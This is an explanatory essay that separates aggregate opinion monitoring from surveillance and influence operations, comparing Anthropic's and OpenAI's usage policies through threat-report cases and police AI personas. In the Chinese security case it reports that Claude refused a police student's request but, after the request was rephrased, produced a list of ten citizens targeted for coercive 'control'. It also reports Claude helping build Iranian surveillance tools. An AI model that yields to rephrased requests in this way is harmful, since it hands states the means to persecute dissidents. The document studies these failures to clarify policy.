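# Where monitoring public discourse ends and running an influence operation begins

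## The activities being separated and who polices them

Companies, political campaigns and governments use AI language models to find out what the public thinks and to write messages that might change public opinion. The firms that supply the models, such as Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), permit much of both. But they prohibit surveillance, which means tracking or profiling identified people without their consent, and influence operations, which are organized efforts to shape opinion by deception, usually about who is behind them.

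Suppose two supermarket chains have just raised their prices. The first has a model read forty thousand public posts and count how many complain about the increase, and about which goods. The second runs the same count, then has the model write three hundred posts praising its prices in the names of invented customers. Both chains learn something about their shoppers, but the second also lies to everyone who reads its posts, even if its prices are fair, because no real customers wrote the posts. The two chains did the same work with the same tool until the second began writing, and much of the difficulty in drawing a line comes from that overlap.

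### How social listening works

Monitoring public discourse, which marketers call social listening, means collecting and analyzing public posts to learn what people say about a product, a person or an issue. The practice is older than language models and usually has five steps.

The analyst first collects posts, using software that searches platforms, review sites and forums for the chain's name plus words like "price" or "expensive". A language model helps by proposing slang, misspellings and foreign terms that the analyst would have missed. The analyst then filters out the junk that makes up much of the results, such as duplicates, advertisements and posts about another company with the same name. Older systems relied on keyword rules, but a model can use the rest of the post to tell whether a complaint about "Orange" concerns a phone company or a fruit.

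Language models have changed the third step, classification, the most. Sentiment analysis, which sorts text by the attitude it expresses, used to require either a list of positive and negative words or a classifier trained on thousands of hand-labeled examples. An analyst can now give a language model categories in plain words, such as "angry about price, angry about quality, neither", and change them by editing the instruction. The model will usually classify a sarcastic comment like "great, another price rise" as a complaint.

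Next, the software counts the labels by week, region or product. Ordinary code counts more reliably than a model, although a model can spot a cluster of complaints that nobody had defined a category for. Classification errors carry through to the counts. If a share *p* of posts are really complaints, and the classifier catches a fraction *s* of them while wrongly flagging a fraction *f* of the rest, the measured share is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. With 10% real complaints, a 90% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the measured share is 13.5%, about a third too high. A careful analyst therefore labels a sample by hand and corrects the figure.

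The last step is the report. A model can draft it, pick out typical posts and answer a manager's follow-up questions. It can also suggest how to respond to the posts, which goes beyond listening.

The process has two weaknesses. Every post carries its author's account name until the aggregation step discards it, so an analyst who keeps the names has started a file on individuals, which the providers' rules on tracking people address. Fake posts also distort the count. A rival surveying the market will count the second chain's three hundred invented customers as real and satisfied.

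### Two definitions of an influence operation

Few people would call the second chain's stunt an influence operation, but whether it counts as one depends on the definition. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, defines covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes", made "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published a month later, uses a looser definition that covers efforts to manipulate the information environment "with the intent to deceive, distort, or covertly influence" what people perceive, believe or do, "typically while concealing the activity's origin, sponsorship, or coordination".

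The important difference between the two definitions is the word "typically" in Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's definition, somebody must be hiding who they are or what they want. Under Anthropic's, hiding is typical but not required, and an intent to deceive or distort is enough. In one of Anthropic's cases, an employee of a Russian state-owned broadcaster used Claude to write tickers, captions and voiceover scripts for live television. Viewers of a state channel know who owns it or can easily find out, but Anthropic could still treat the work as part of an influence operation if it was intended to distort. Under OpenAI's definition, one would have to identify a hidden intention, which is a loose test because nearly every advertiser hides some of its intentions.

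The contrast is limited because OpenAI was defining *covert* operations, which involve concealment by definition, and Anthropic grouped the broadcaster's employee with others who did launder Russian material through supposedly independent channels. But the two companies still differ on named speakers who mislead.

The definitions also differ in subject. OpenAI's covers public opinion and political outcomes, an awkward fit for a supermarket's prices, while Anthropic's covers public discourse of any kind. This makes no practical difference to the second chain, because both companies forbid its posts under other rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* explicitly prohibits fake reviews, in the same clause as sockpuppets (accounts run under invented identities) and astroturfing (making a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous support). OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit deceit, spam and impersonation.

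Neither definition requires that the message be false or that anyone believe it. The operation that OpenAI exposed in August promoted a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, many of them from respectable scholarship. Much of the site could have passed a fact-check, but the operation misrepresented whose work it was and who was promoting it.

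### Actor, behavior, content

Camille François, then at the network-analysis firm Graphika, distinguished three grounds for objecting to a campaign in a 2019 paper, *Actors, Behaviors, Content*. A campaign can be objectionable because of who runs it (a foreign intelligence service posing as a citizens' group, say), how it works (large numbers of fake accounts, bought engagement) or what it spreads (falsehoods, incitement). François complained that people arguing about disinformation kept confusing the three, and so proposed remedies for one that did nothing about another.

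Under this framework, the supermarkets differ only in their behavior. They are the same sort of company, and the content could match word for word, since a real customer might well post "prices here are still fair". Anthropic's policy describes itself in broadly similar terms, with rules that concern how people use the product and exclude no industry or line of business as such.

Providers police actors and content as well as behavior. Anthropic blocks access from Iran and OpenAI allows none from Russia, so an operator in Mashhad or Moscow breaks the rules by using the service at all. Anthropic also forbids misleading claims about candidates or voting procedures, regardless of whose name is on them. OpenAI's August report follows a similar scheme, with headings for the actor, the activity that involved AI, the activity that did not, and the impact. Splitting behavior in two was a sensible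 change for an AI company, which can observe only the activity that involves its AI.

### What a provider sees and what a platform sees

A platform, meaning a service such as X or Facebook where the public reads the posts, usually encounters an operation once the content is circulating. It can see when accounts were created, what they post and which of them move together, but it rarely sees the planning. An AI provider can see the planning because its customers type their plans, target lists and drafts into its product, sometimes weeks before anything appears. It then loses sight of the operation when the content is published. Anthropic says, "Our visibility into these operations ends once it's live." After that, its investigators depend on public sources, data from other companies and journalists.

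One of Anthropic's cases shows how different an operation can look to the public and to an AI company. Readers saw about 70 news sites that seemed to be independent local newsrooms. X hosted 70 matching accounts and more than 250 others that commented on and spread the articles. Anthropic saw a single customer account, which it traced to a French digital advertising agency, but it could not confirm who had paid for the work.

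One man in Bangladesh used Claude to generate at least 1,500 invented headlines and 300 false stories. Anthropic found matching videos on several services but could not identify the channels that carried the full output.

Some of what providers see is office work rather than propaganda. The accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports and to write code to automate logins across several platforms. Four months later, OpenAI banned a Russian group active in Latin America that mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI mostly did not see that group creating campaign material with its models. Such reports help investigators, but people exaggerate when writing to their bosses. NPR's *OpenAI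 caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how OpenAI had to look for the effects that the operators were boasting about.

An AI provider that sees only part of an operation has more trouble judging requests to monitor discourse than requests to write fake posts. A request to sort five hundred posts by attitude looks the same whoever sends it. One of the operators behind the Burke Institute campaign repeatedly asked ChatGPT for Russian-language summaries of what certain Telegram channels were posting, which any press office might do. The requests looked suspicious only alongside the operator's other activity, such as making logos for those same channels. This is presumably why OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach built on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". But if an operator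 spreads the work over several providers, each sees only a fragment, and the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, sees none of the work done with it.

The law applies separately from provider and platform rules. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited fake consumer reviews and testimonials, including AI-written ones, since October 2024, so the second supermarket risks a penalty there whatever its provider or platform decides. Providers can also forbid lawful activity. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page that supplements its policy, lets campaigns summarize polls and analyze trends but forbids them to produce campaign messages at scale, which is ordinary and lawful for a campaign. A provider's decision to close an account or a platform's decision to take down a post doesn't settle whether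 anyone broke the law, and OpenAI's policy warns that its rules are no substitute for legal requirements.

### How far an operation spread

Investigators on both sides mostly use *The Breakout Scale* to judge whether an operation mattered. Ben Nimmo published it with the Brookings Institution in 2020, also while at Graphika. It sorts operations into six categories by where their content traveled.

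| Category | How far the content has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Either several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream news or broadcasting |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it |
| Six | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence |

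Anthropic put the French agency's 70 sites in Category Two because it found no sign that anyone outside the network had picked up their stories. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because a local radio station broadcast its material daily. OpenAI placed the Burke Institute campaign at the lower end of Category Three. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the Russian group in Latin America Category Five, the first operation at that level that OpenAI had disrupted.

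These ratings are judgments and are not always consistent. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, though it said it had no evidence that they reached a wider audience. A thousand-account network aimed at Malaysia was also on several platforms with no known wider audience, but it got a Two. On Nimmo's wording, both look like Twos. The scale also measures only how far content spreads, not whether it changed anyone's mind. It cannot help decide whether something is an influence operation, because an honest supermarket advertisement shared by a film star would spread as far as a Category Five operation.

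### The reports and the rules now in force

AI companies wrote rules before they began enforcing them publicly. OpenAI's policy changelog shows that the company already prohibited tweet and Instagram generators in February 2021. By September 2023, Anthropic had banned misleading reviews, tracking people without consent, and coordinated inauthentic behavior, the platforms' term for accounts working together under false pretenses.

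AI providers began publishing threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and stopped, in early 2024. Facebook had published accounts of its own takedowns since 2018. OpenAI's first report, in February 2024, covered hackers working for states, and its second, that May, covered covert influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, looked back on two and a half years of such reporting. Anthropic's first report, in March 2025, described a single case of influence-as-a-service, in which a private firm sells covert influence to clients. Anthropic published further reports in August and November 2025, and its September 2026 report describes nine influence operations.

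Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* (2026) is newer than all of those cases. The company announced it on October 8, with an effective date of November 12, 2026. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the earlier version already prohibited networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, but in clauses scattered over the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new version gathers these clauses into a single section on deceptive campaigns, which applies to both political and commercial deception. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the two versions and found that the enforcement clause had also changed. Anthropic used to act if it *learned* of a violation, and now it may act if it *suspects* one. The older version, in force from September 15, 2025, applied to the operations in Anthropic's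 September report.

OpenAI's current policy took effect on November 20, 2026, eight days after Anthropic's. It covers deception much more briefly and leaves the details on campaigning to the help page. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access if it "reasonably" believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, and users can appeal.

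## Measuring opinion and tracking people

The policies now in force allow a supermarket to use Claude or ChatGPT to count complaints about its prices, but not to track the people who complained. Counting complaints is aggregate monitoring, in which an analyst reads many people's posts to learn about the group and has no further use for their names. Tracking the people who complained is surveillance. Both start with the same posts, so it helps to ask whether the analyst is studying a population or a named person, whether that person consented, what the result is for, and what its recipient can do to the people it identifies.

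### The four tests

Errors are one reason the first question matters. The supermarket's classifier caught 90% of the posts it was looking for and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. Suppose a security service runs an equally good classifier over 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to protest organizers. It flags 90 organizers and 495 other people. Someone who only wants to know how common organizers are can correct for these errors. The flagged share is 5.85%, and (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) gives 1%, the true figure. But this correction can't identify which 90 of the 585 people flagged are organizers, and about 85% of the people on the list are there by mistake.

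An analyst studying a population can also single out one person by accident. If the analyst splits forty thousand posts by fifty towns, six age groups and four kinds of complaint, the average cell of the table holds 33 posts, but some cells will probably hold only one, and a neighbor may well know who wrote it. Quoting a post can identify its author too, since anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine. A careful analyst merges small groups and paraphrases posts instead of quoting them.

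Consent matters less when an analyst counts the opinions of forty thousand people than when the analyst follows one particular person. Nobody asks the forty thousand for permission, and few would object to being counted. But a public post is a poor substitute for permission to track its author. Someone who complains about bread on X has agreed to let strangers read the complaint, but hardly to let a shop record everything they post afterwards.

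A report's purpose and its recipient's power matter even when it names no one. A map of the neighborhoods where people talk most about a planned march contains only aggregate data, but a bus company could use it to add services and a police force could use it to close the streets. The recipient's power matters most when the report names people, because a supermarket can apologize to its critics, ignore them or perhaps refuse to serve them, whereas a state can detain them.

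### Anthropic's surveillance clauses

Anthropic covers surveillance, censorship and law enforcement in one section of its policy. The section's broadest clause forbids users to "target or track a person" without consent by monitoring, among other things, their location, communications, associations or online activities. It applies to both live monitoring and data collected earlier. Cornelißen's guide for German product teams, *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026), points out that the clause therefore covers a company that searches old logs or chat histories to follow individuals, just as it covers one that watches them live.

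The clause doesn't require bad intent or private information. Read literally, it would stop a press office from having Claude summarize a minister's overnight posts, because posting is an online activity and the minister hasn't consented. Anthropic presumably doesn't mean this, and "target" suggests something more hostile than reading a politician's announcements, but the section has no exception for public figures.

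Another clause forbids building or improving tools for surveillance that the section prohibits. Without it, a user could have Claude write the software and then carry out the surveillance elsewhere. Anthropic found that a consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant did not shut it down.

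Anthropic forbids users to unmask people behind anonymous accounts or compile dossiers on individuals when the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. A separate privacy clause covers profiles assembled from several sources and sold or shared without the individuals' knowledge and agreement, but only if this furthers another prohibited use. An ordinary sales list may well fall outside both clauses. Anthropic also forbids scoring people's trustworthiness or social behavior unless they have consented or been notified.

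The rule on censorship depends on who the client is. Users may not "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization", yet a platform may have Claude sort the very same posts for removal under its own rules, because Anthropic exempts content moderation. Police forces also face limits of their own. They may not use Claude to suggest whom to investigate or arrest, but they may use it for legal research. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) had already described the company's stance as restricting surveillance, tracking and profiling while supporting "appropriate back-office and analytical use cases". (Anthropic can also negotiate different terms with government customers.)

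The section ends with exceptions. Users may track people who have agreed to it, as in fraud detection on a bank account. They may also do "aggregated or anonymized analysis", content moderation, authorized security research and journalism, "provided these activities are not used for the purposes prohibited above". Cornelißen tells product teams that aggregate analysis without personal data is unproblematic, which is right for most of them but leaves out this condition. A count of protest talk by neighborhood contains no personal data, but a police force that used it to choose whom to investigate would fall outside the exception. Anthropic does not specify how large a group must be for an analysis to count as aggregated.

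### Is a sentiment score an inferred emotion?

The same section forbids users to build or support systems or techniques that "infer emotions of a natural person", except for medical or safety reasons. ("Natural person" is the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company.) Suppose the supermarket has Claude score every post by one named customer from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). It is unclear whether this breaks the emotion clause.

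One argument against treating sentiment analysis as emotion recognition is that it measures an attitude toward something. A customer who writes "the bread costs too much" has a low opinion of the price but may be cheerful. Another argument comes from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which uses much the same language as Anthropic's clause about natural persons and medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Typed words are not biometric data, so if Anthropic meant the term as the Act does, its clause does not cover a score based on text.

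But Anthropic put a biometric limit in another clause of the same section, which forbids inferring people's race or politics from their biometric data, so the lack of one in this clause is probably meaningful. Many sentiment systems also use labels that plainly name emotions. The supermarket's categories included "angry about price", and attaching that label to a named customer means inferring an emotion.

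The most workable reading is to go by the label, so that "negative about prices" counts as an opinion and "angry" or "anxious" counts as an emotion. This distinction hardly matters for the customer whose every post the supermarket scores, because the supermarket is tracking her online activities whatever labels it uses. It matters more for one-off uses. For example, a help desk might have Claude pick out furious emails so that a senior colleague can answer them first. That infers a person's emotion for a reason that is neither medical nor related to safety, so on the plain wording Anthropic forbids it unless the customers agreed, even though it is among the least harmful uses of its kind.

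The clause on inferring emotions also affects aggregate work. To count angry posts, a model must first classify each post as angry or not, and each post was written by a person. The exception for aggregated analysis ought to cover this, but it excludes analysis used for prohibited purposes, and inferring emotions is listed as prohibited. The sensible solution is to treat each post's label as an intermediate step that nobody looks up by name. A cautious analyst would have the model classify opinions rather than feelings and would remove account names before giving it the posts.

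### OpenAI's shorter rules

OpenAI spreads its rules on surveillance across headings on privacy, protecting people and "empowering" them, rather than putting the rules in a single section. Several of these rules are narrower than Anthropic's.

| Activity | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Following one person's public posts | Forbids it without consent | Has no specific rule; its privacy rule protects "private or sensitive information" |
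| Rating individuals | Forbids scoring trustworthiness or social behavior without notice or consent | Forbids classifying people by social behavior or personal traits |
| Inferring emotions | Forbids it except for medical or safety reasons | Forbids it at work and in education, with the same exceptions |
| Building surveillance tools | Forbids it explicitly | Has no separate rule |
| Finding posts for a government to censor | Forbids it explicitly | Forbids interference with human rights |
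| Police and intelligence work | Forbids tracking and decisions about suspects | Requires its own review and approval |
| Aggregate analysis | Allows it on a condition | Has no explicit exception |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules differ most on public posts. OpenAI forbids attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". A complaint about bread is neither private nor sensitive, but a year of somebody's posts may be enough to work out their religion, their health or how they vote. OpenAI separately prohibits "inferring sensitive attributes" of individuals. An analyst therefore breaks OpenAI's rules by inferring such things about a person, but may break Anthropic's just by tracking the person.

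A manager who checked staff emails for anger would break OpenAI's emotion rule. A help desk that checks customer emails the same way is less likely to break it, because its customers are neither employees nor students.

OpenAI's human rights rule is vague, but it fits the case of dissidents better than the privacy rule does. People who call others to a demonstration want the call to be public, but they lose the ability to assemble safely when a hostile government reads it. OpenAI forbids using its services to interfere with people's "exercise of human rights". Its policy of October 29, 2025 already required approval for national security and intelligence work, and the version of November 20, 2026 added law enforcement. The OpenAI cases described below predate both versions.

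### Monitoring that providers treated as misuse

The earliest of those cases appears in OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025). A cluster of accounts, probably in China, used ChatGPT to write sales descriptions for a tool called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the descriptions, the tool collected posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, looked for conversations about Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights demonstrations, and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. Another account in the cluster used ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to run the tool. The code mostly called a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool ran on OpenAI's models.

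The only evidence about the client came from the sellers, who had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI couldn't verify these claims or see whether anybody had deployed the code, but the pitch shows what the sellers thought a client would pay for. A call to protest is about an event, so the first test might classify the tool as aggregate monitoring. But the recipient's power counts heavily against the tool, because an agent who knows the time and place of a protest can photograph everyone who attends.

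OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) described another such product. (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.) A user who may have been connecting from China asked ChatGPT for promotional materials and project plans for a social media "probe", purportedly for a government client. The probe would scan six platforms for what the user called extremist speech, and for ethnic, religious and political content. Here too, the user didn't use ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that any Chinese government body had used the probe.

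A second user, whom OpenAI considered likely to be connected to a government entity, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people classed as Uyghur-related were traveling. The user did not define "high-risk." Others asked who was funding an X account that criticized the Chinese government and who had organized a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organizers. One user asked for a daily summary of news relevant to China, including on sensitive topics such as the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, a request any newsroom might make.

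Anthropic's cases from the first half of 2026 are more serious because Claude did the analysis. In one, which Anthropic labels GTG-14022, Claude processed between 15 and more than 30 foreign news articles a day. The operator described the work as "public opinion monitoring", a term that in Chinese official usage covers managing opinion as well as tracking it. Claude scored each item for political sensitivity and rewrote it according to set rules, changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and putting "human rights violations" in scare quotes, then compiled the results into a briefing for officials. Many governments have staff summarize the foreign press every day. These briefings differed in their slant, and they also catalogued dissidents, labor and student activists and diaspora communities as threats to stability. Some recommended enforcement that only a state could carry out.

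Anthropic concluded with medium confidence that the operator was a contractor for government clients, likely in state security or propaganda. It didn't identify the client. The briefings were perhaps the best evidence about the recipient, since they advised what a ministry should do to an activist, and a private company has little use for such advice.

GTG-14021 covers three users whom Anthropic links to local Chinese security bodies. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to extract material through a browser, query a government surveillance database and send supervisors daily reports. The unit also followed a well-known overseas account that collects protest footage from inside China. A state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on overseas activists. It also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in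 Vancouver, the sort of information the Peer Review tool was supposed to find. The bureau then turned its method into a manual that included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the state.

The third user, a police academy student, asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the student rephrased the request, it produced a document naming ten private citizens for "control", under headings such as stopping them from submitting petitions, summoning them for coercive "talks" and closely monitoring their movements. All four tests give the same result here. Anthropic admits that its safeguards performed unevenly, since Claude gave way in this case and complied over many sessions in another. The links Anthropic draws between the users and specific security bodies are assessments, and it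 doesn't report what happened to the ten citizens.

The Iranian case, GTG-34007, shows most clearly how opinion research can turn into a list of names. One unit used Claude to run social-network analysis on 155,216 tweets. Anthropic doesn't describe the method in detail, but analysts usually map which accounts reply to or repost each other, then look for those that draw the most replies and reposts or that connect otherwise separate groups. Marketers find influencers in much the same way. The Iranian unit's analysis produced a list of 39 named opposition and diaspora accounts. The unit also had Claude build the front end for a case-management system called Arman, in which a person's file held their national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labeled "action".

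A second unit, based in the city of Qom, fed the same system. It used Claude to write tools for unmasking people, including a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times utility and harvested users' identities from social networks. Anthropic was highly confident that both units belonged to Iranian paramilitary or domestic security bodies, and it banned 16 accounts. Anthropic reports that the first unit's organization claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling but let through many requests to build surveillance software, presumably because it couldn't tell from a request to fix a web form whom the form was for.

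### Critics, journalists and ministries

The same four questions are harder to answer about a company that wants a list of its loudest critics than about a security service. If the supermarket asks for the week's twenty most-shared complaints and answers them publicly, it is dealing with posts, and the people who wrote them would probably welcome a reply. If it keeps the twenty names and has Claude check every Monday what those people have written since, it is tracking them, and Anthropic's clause applies even if the supermarket never uses the results. OpenAI's privacy rule wouldn't obviously protect public complaints, but its ban on classifying people by their social behavior might, because "loudest critic" is such a classification.

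Some firms already sell something close to the second version. Dupré (2026), in *Y Combinator "Customer Surveillance" Startup*, reported on Outlit, whose AI agents constantly watch the customers of business-to-business companies and compile dossiers on them. The startup predicts that every company will soon "assign an AI agent to every customer". The customers being watched are often firms, which aren't people in the sense of Anthropic's clause, though the employees who act for them are. A sales contract might also contain some form of consent, whereas a supermarket's critics have signed no contract.

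A journalist who maps the accounts behind a hoax does almost exactly what the Iranian unit did, starting with a mass of tweets and ending with named accounts, and can't ask for consent without giving the investigation away. The journalist differs in purpose and power. A journalist can publish but not arrest, and the people on the map can reply or sue. Exposure can still cost somebody a job or bring a mob to their door. Anthropic exempts journalism on the condition that it doesn't serve a prohibited purpose. Tracking people is itself on the prohibited list, so a strictly literal reading would deny the exemption to any journalist who needed it for this work. The condition makes more sense as a rule against using journalism as a cover. Under that reading, a reporter for a state news agency who hands the map to the interior ministry would lose the exemption, while one who publishes it would keep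 it. OpenAI has no exemption for journalists, so they have to rely on its privacy rule not covering most public posts.

Government units that monitor disinformation are even harder to classify. A health ministry that counts false claims about a vaccine each week is doing aggregate monitoring, and it could reasonably ask for the hundred most-shared false posts to rebut them. If it sends the same list to platforms and asks them to remove the posts, it may be identifying content to censor. The ministry could argue that platforms decide under their own rules and are free to refuse, while critics would argue that companies seldom feel free to refuse a government that regulates them. Anthropic doesn't define "censor", and the ministry could send the model the same request whether it planned to rebut the posts or ask platforms to remove them.

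A monitoring unit that looks for coordinated fake accounts can't work with counts alone, because analysts have to compare individual accounts to detect coordination. It will therefore collect names, including those of real people who happen to agree with the fake accounts. A decent unit would judge posts by whether they are false or come from fake accounts, delete bystanders' data and keep the results from the police. GTG-14022, by contrast, scored material by political sensitivity, so a true report could score as high as a false one. Under OpenAI's current policy, a unit working on foreign interference for a security ministry would need approval, while one in a health ministry probably would not.

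### Police personas that talk in order to watch

In all these cases the watchers could have done their work without speaking to anyone. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, an April 2025 investigation produced with support from Wired, described Overwatch, which the New York company Massive Blue sells to police departments. Its AI-generated personas, by contrast, can hold conversations with suspects by text message and on social media. The intended targets included suspected drug and human traffickers, but also "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists. Documents that 404 Media obtained through public records requests showed departments near the Mexican border paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for Overwatch.

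Overwatch starts with ordinary monitoring. According to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, it scans open social media and other channels for potential suspects before adopting a persona. Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI personas go undercover for cops online*, which draws on the Wired report, reports that Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract for round-the-clock monitoring and up to 50 personas. The state paid with a grant meant to prevent human trafficking. The personas on offer ranged from a 14-year-old boy to a "college protestor" and an "external recruiter for protests".

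It is less clear what the personas have done. The headline of Raw Story's *Cops deploy undercover AI bots to infiltrate college protests* goes further than the original reporting, which showed what the company had offered and what police had bought, and described personas "designed to" interact with protesters. 404 Media knew of no arrests resulting from the system as of summer 2024. The Blaze's *New AI policing program could entrap innocent Americans* reports that Massive Blue's co-founder, Mike McGraw, wouldn't explain how the program works or which departments use it, because disclosure could jeopardize investigations and endanger victims. That concern is fair in a trafficking case, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to say whether anyone has used the system on students.

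By the four tests, using Overwatch against protesters is surveillance. The police look for particular people without their consent, for law enforcement purposes, and can arrest whoever they find. Running such a system on Claude would break Anthropic's tracking clause, which lists "monitoring in law enforcement investigations" as an example. It would also break the ban on fake personas, which covers misleading people about whether they are talking to a human, even if nobody tries to change their opinions. Under OpenAI's current rules, a police force would need approval to run it on ChatGPT's models, and the ban on impersonation would still apply.

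Yet Overwatch isn't an influence operation in OpenAI's sense, because its personas deceive people to learn about them, not to sway public opinion or an election. Undercover officers have long worked this way, and courts often accept it in trafficking cases. Protest is different because it is usually lawful, and people who suspect that a fellow protester is a police bot may stop speaking freely. WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026), an August radio segment, discussed that constitutional question in relation to a company offering AI personas to police departments across the United States. An officer who only reads a public forum doesn't change the discussion, but the "external recruiter" persona gives people a reason to plan a protest, so nobody can tell afterwards how much of what the police recorded would have happened anyway.

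## Persuasion by a speaker who is named

Police who run an Overwatch persona hide who they are but don't try to change anyone's opinions. The first supermarket, which only counted complaints, could try to change shoppers' opinions under its own name by having Claude write an answer to the most common complaint and posting it from the chain's account.

Open persuasion is advertising, advocacy or campaigning whose source the audience can see. The source is whoever is responsible for the message, so a well-known blogger whom the chain secretly pays isn't speaking openly. The chain wants to change minds as much as its rival with the three hundred invented customers does. If that aim made something an influence operation, every charity appeal and election leaflet would be one. The two providers' definitions avoid this by also requiring deceit or concealment.

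The named source of a message need not have written it. Anthropic's policy of June 2024 treated automatic publishing of AI-written journalism and media content as a high-risk use, which required human review and a notice that AI was involved. Rijo found that the November 2026 version had dropped this use from the high-risk list. Chatbots that talk to the public must still disclose that they are AI, but an AI-written leaflet doesn't need a notice. Voters have always treated speechwriters in roughly the same way, and don't mind much who drafted a speech as long as the candidate takes responsibility for it.

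### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Manipulation changes what people think or do by impairing their judgment or exploiting a weakness. Suppose a lender's chatbot detects that a customer is panicking about rent and tells them that the loan offer will expire in ten minutes. The customer knows the message comes from the lender, but it still manipulates them by leaving them no time to think, and it would do so even if the deadline were real.

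Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define it as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions, which explains why a trick often fails once its target notices it. But a guilt trip can work even on someone who recognizes it. A definition based on impaired judgment covers both cases, but makes it harder to say when an appeal to emotion is manipulative. A charity that shows donors a hungry child is appealing to pity, which is a reasonable response to hunger. The appeal becomes manipulative when the pity no longer has much to do with the facts, or when the charity targets donors because they are confused or grieving.

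Anthropic forbids products and services that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". The wording resembles a prohibition in the EU's AI Act, but omits the Act's requirement that the technique cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Because Anthropic's clause covers a "product or service", it fits the lender's chatbot better than a single overwrought fundraising letter. OpenAI forbids using its services to "manipulate or deceive people" or to exploit their vulnerabilities, but doesn't define "manipulate" or "deceive".

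The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, treat ordinary political persuasion as acceptable. Models may write persuasive political content for a general audience and may draw on published research about a demographic group, but they should refuse a clear instruction to manipulate the views of a person or group by exploiting their particular characteristics.

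### OpenAI's ban on campaigning

OpenAI's usage policy prohibits political campaigning, lobbying and election interference in the same line. The ban applies to a candidate who signs every message as well as to a troll farm.

By March 2023, OpenAI's policy forbade producing campaign materials in high volumes, aiming them at specific demographics, and building products for campaigning or lobbying. In May 2023, the news site Semafor reported that FiscalNote, a Washington company that sells policy-tracking and advocacy software, had announced it would use OpenAI's technology with VoterVoice, its tool for helping organizations get their supporters to write to lawmakers. FiscalNote amended the announcement after Semafor's inquiries. Its clients were organizations with real members, and nobody had accused it of inventing citizens. Helping those organizations lobby was enough to conflict with the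 policy.

In August 2023, the Washington Post's *ChatGPT breaks its own rules on political messages* showed that ChatGPT would readily write a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump. OpenAI told the paper that it wanted to avoid accidentally blocking harmless material, such as public health campaigns or marketing for small businesses. Such material is hard to distinguish from political messages with a filter.

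OpenAI's help page now defines political campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. It gives these examples, which it describes as non-exhaustive:

| Allowed | Prohibited |
|---|---|
| Internal staff memos, briefings, planning documents and event logistics | Campaign emails, texts, direct messages, robocalls and push notifications |
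| Summaries of research, public records, polls and surveys for internal use | Assessing which individual voter, donor, supporter or audience should get which message |
| Help with speeches, scripts or talking points that a person will deliver | Posts, comments, replies to messages, and personalized material such as ads |
| Brainstorming slogans or themes that someone will deliver | Individualized or segmented messages for distribution, even if a human reviews them first |
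| Organizing or analyzing data for operations, budgeting, policy development or trends | Public-facing chatbots, agents or automated systems that interact with voters, donors, supporters or the media |
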